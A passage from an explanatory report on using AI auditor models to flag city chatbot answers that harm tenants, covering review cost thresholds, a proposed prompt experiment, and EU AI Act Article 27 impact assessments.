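If a missed harm costs a tenant $2,000 and staff can fix it once they know about it, the extra flags are worth reviewing in the first two rows but not in the third. The break-even point is about 1.5 harmful conversations per 1,000, or about three if staff can fix only half of the harms they find. For a harm that costs only $20, such as an hour wasted on the phone, the extra flags aren't worth reviewing even when one conversation in ten is harmful.

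These averages combine the first extra flags with later ones, which cost more per harm caught because an auditor that lowers its threshold adds the most suspicious cases first. Under the bell-curve model behind d′, with 100 harmful conversations per 1,000, the cost per harm caught rises from about $23 for the first extra flags to about $54 for the last. A city that valued each catch at $40 would do best to add only some of the extra flags. In general, a flag is worth reviewing if its chance of being a real harm exceeds the cost of the review divided by the value of catching the harm. For a $2,000 harm, the chance needs to exceed only one in 300, which suggests that many audits of serious harms should flag far more cases than they do.

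The city pays for the reviews, but the tenant bears most of the harm they miss, so a city that considers only its own budget will stop reviewing too early.

A neutral prompt with a lower cutoff would catch the same 80 harms with about five more false flags, so prompting from the tenant's perspective saves only about five reviews, or $33.

### An experiment that would test the technique directly

Researchers could settle much of the question for one kind of system by starting with conversations in which the chatbot's answer served the tenant well. They would then plant a harm in a copy of each conversation by changing one thing, such as moving the deadline from the first line to a clause near the end, while keeping the tenant, topic and facts the same. Planted harms are limited to what the researchers can think of, so the test should also include some real conversations that ended in stopped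 payments.

Tenants would confirm the labels before any model saw the cases. Each tenant would read only one version of any pair and say what they would do next. A change would count as harmful if clearly more tenants missed a required step after reading the changed version. Having 40 tenants read each version of 1,000 pairs would take 80,000 readings, which is impractical. If tenants checked only four pairs for each of 20 kinds of change, 6,400 readings would be enough, or 320 tenants reading 20 answers each. This assumes that a kind of change that harms readers in four conversations also harms them in the others.

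Several auditor models from different companies would then score every case from 0 to 100 under at least these prompts:

- the neutral prompt
- the neutral prompt with the tenant's circumstances as plain facts
- the tram driver's prompt, with the same facts
- imagine-other and imagine-self prompts, again with the same facts
- a neutral instruction to list each step the tenant must take and its deadline

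The last one is there because people think concretely when somebody simply asks them to, and it may do the job without any imagining.

To match the thresholds, the researchers would choose a cutoff for each model and prompt at which the model flags 5% of a separate set of harmless cases. Any remaining difference in the share of harms caught would then reflect how well the model tells harmful cases from harmless ones, which d′ measures. If the model caught 60% of the harms with the neutral prompt, a gain of 0.3 in d′ would raise that to 71%. An 80% chance of detecting such a gain would require about 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, or roughly half as many if the model's verdicts on the same case under two prompts had a correlation of 0.5. A flag would count as a catch only if the model named the planted cause.

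The technique would pass if an imagining prompt beat both the plain-facts prompt and the tram driver's prompt on most of the models. If it beat only the bare neutral prompt, the city should supply the facts and leave out the imagining. A gain that disappeared once the thresholds were matched would be a reason to lower the cutoff. The researchers should register these conclusions in advance.

### What official assessments ask about affected people

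Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will soon require public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. The amended article, reproduced on a private website as RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lists six things to describe. Two concern affected people directly: the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. The others cover how the organisation will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation must send the results to the market surveillance authority.

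The article does not settle whether the city's chatbot counts as high-risk, since it gives advice and does not decide who receives benefits.

The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the systems concerned. High-risk systems already in use by that date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that launched a high-risk system in 2027 could therefore have almost three more years to comply. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

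The questionnaire organisations will have to fill in is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027 and describes plans for an automated version. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation on the questionnaire.

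The Act does not require anyone to ask affected people about an individual system. *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists housing among the public services concerned, but says only that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups where appropriate. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer federation CECU criticises the minimal procedural safeguards and calls for active participation. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum, so national governments may be able to demand more.

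Elsewhere, much of the guidance is voluntary. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and societies. According to the software vendor Aona AI, the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organisations identify impacts in a stage called Map. The framework also recommends collecting feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. Aona AI also reports that a Colorado law taking effect in January 2027 replaces mandatory impact assessments with transparency duties.

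Article 27 does not prescribe how an organisation must find the specific risks of harm, so the city could use a model to draft a list of possible risks from a simulated standpoint, and then check them. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) reports that many who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess these risks systematically.

The list might be most useful where a city would otherwise copy from its privacy paperwork. The amended article lets organisations reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment. But according to Rijo, the note for EU-funded researchers argues that such assessments give limited attention to other rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) presents the note as expert advice, not official guidance. Someone doing a privacy review would have little reason to mention a deadline that tenants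 overlook.

A simulated tenant can't replace the people the recital and NIST's framework refer to. It represents nobody, and its output comes from software the city set up. If the city ran a prompt and reported that it had "considered the views of immigrant tenants", the supervising authority could easily believe that somebody had spoken to them. The assessment should therefore record which risks a model suggested, which ones tenants raised or confirmed, and which nobody has checked.
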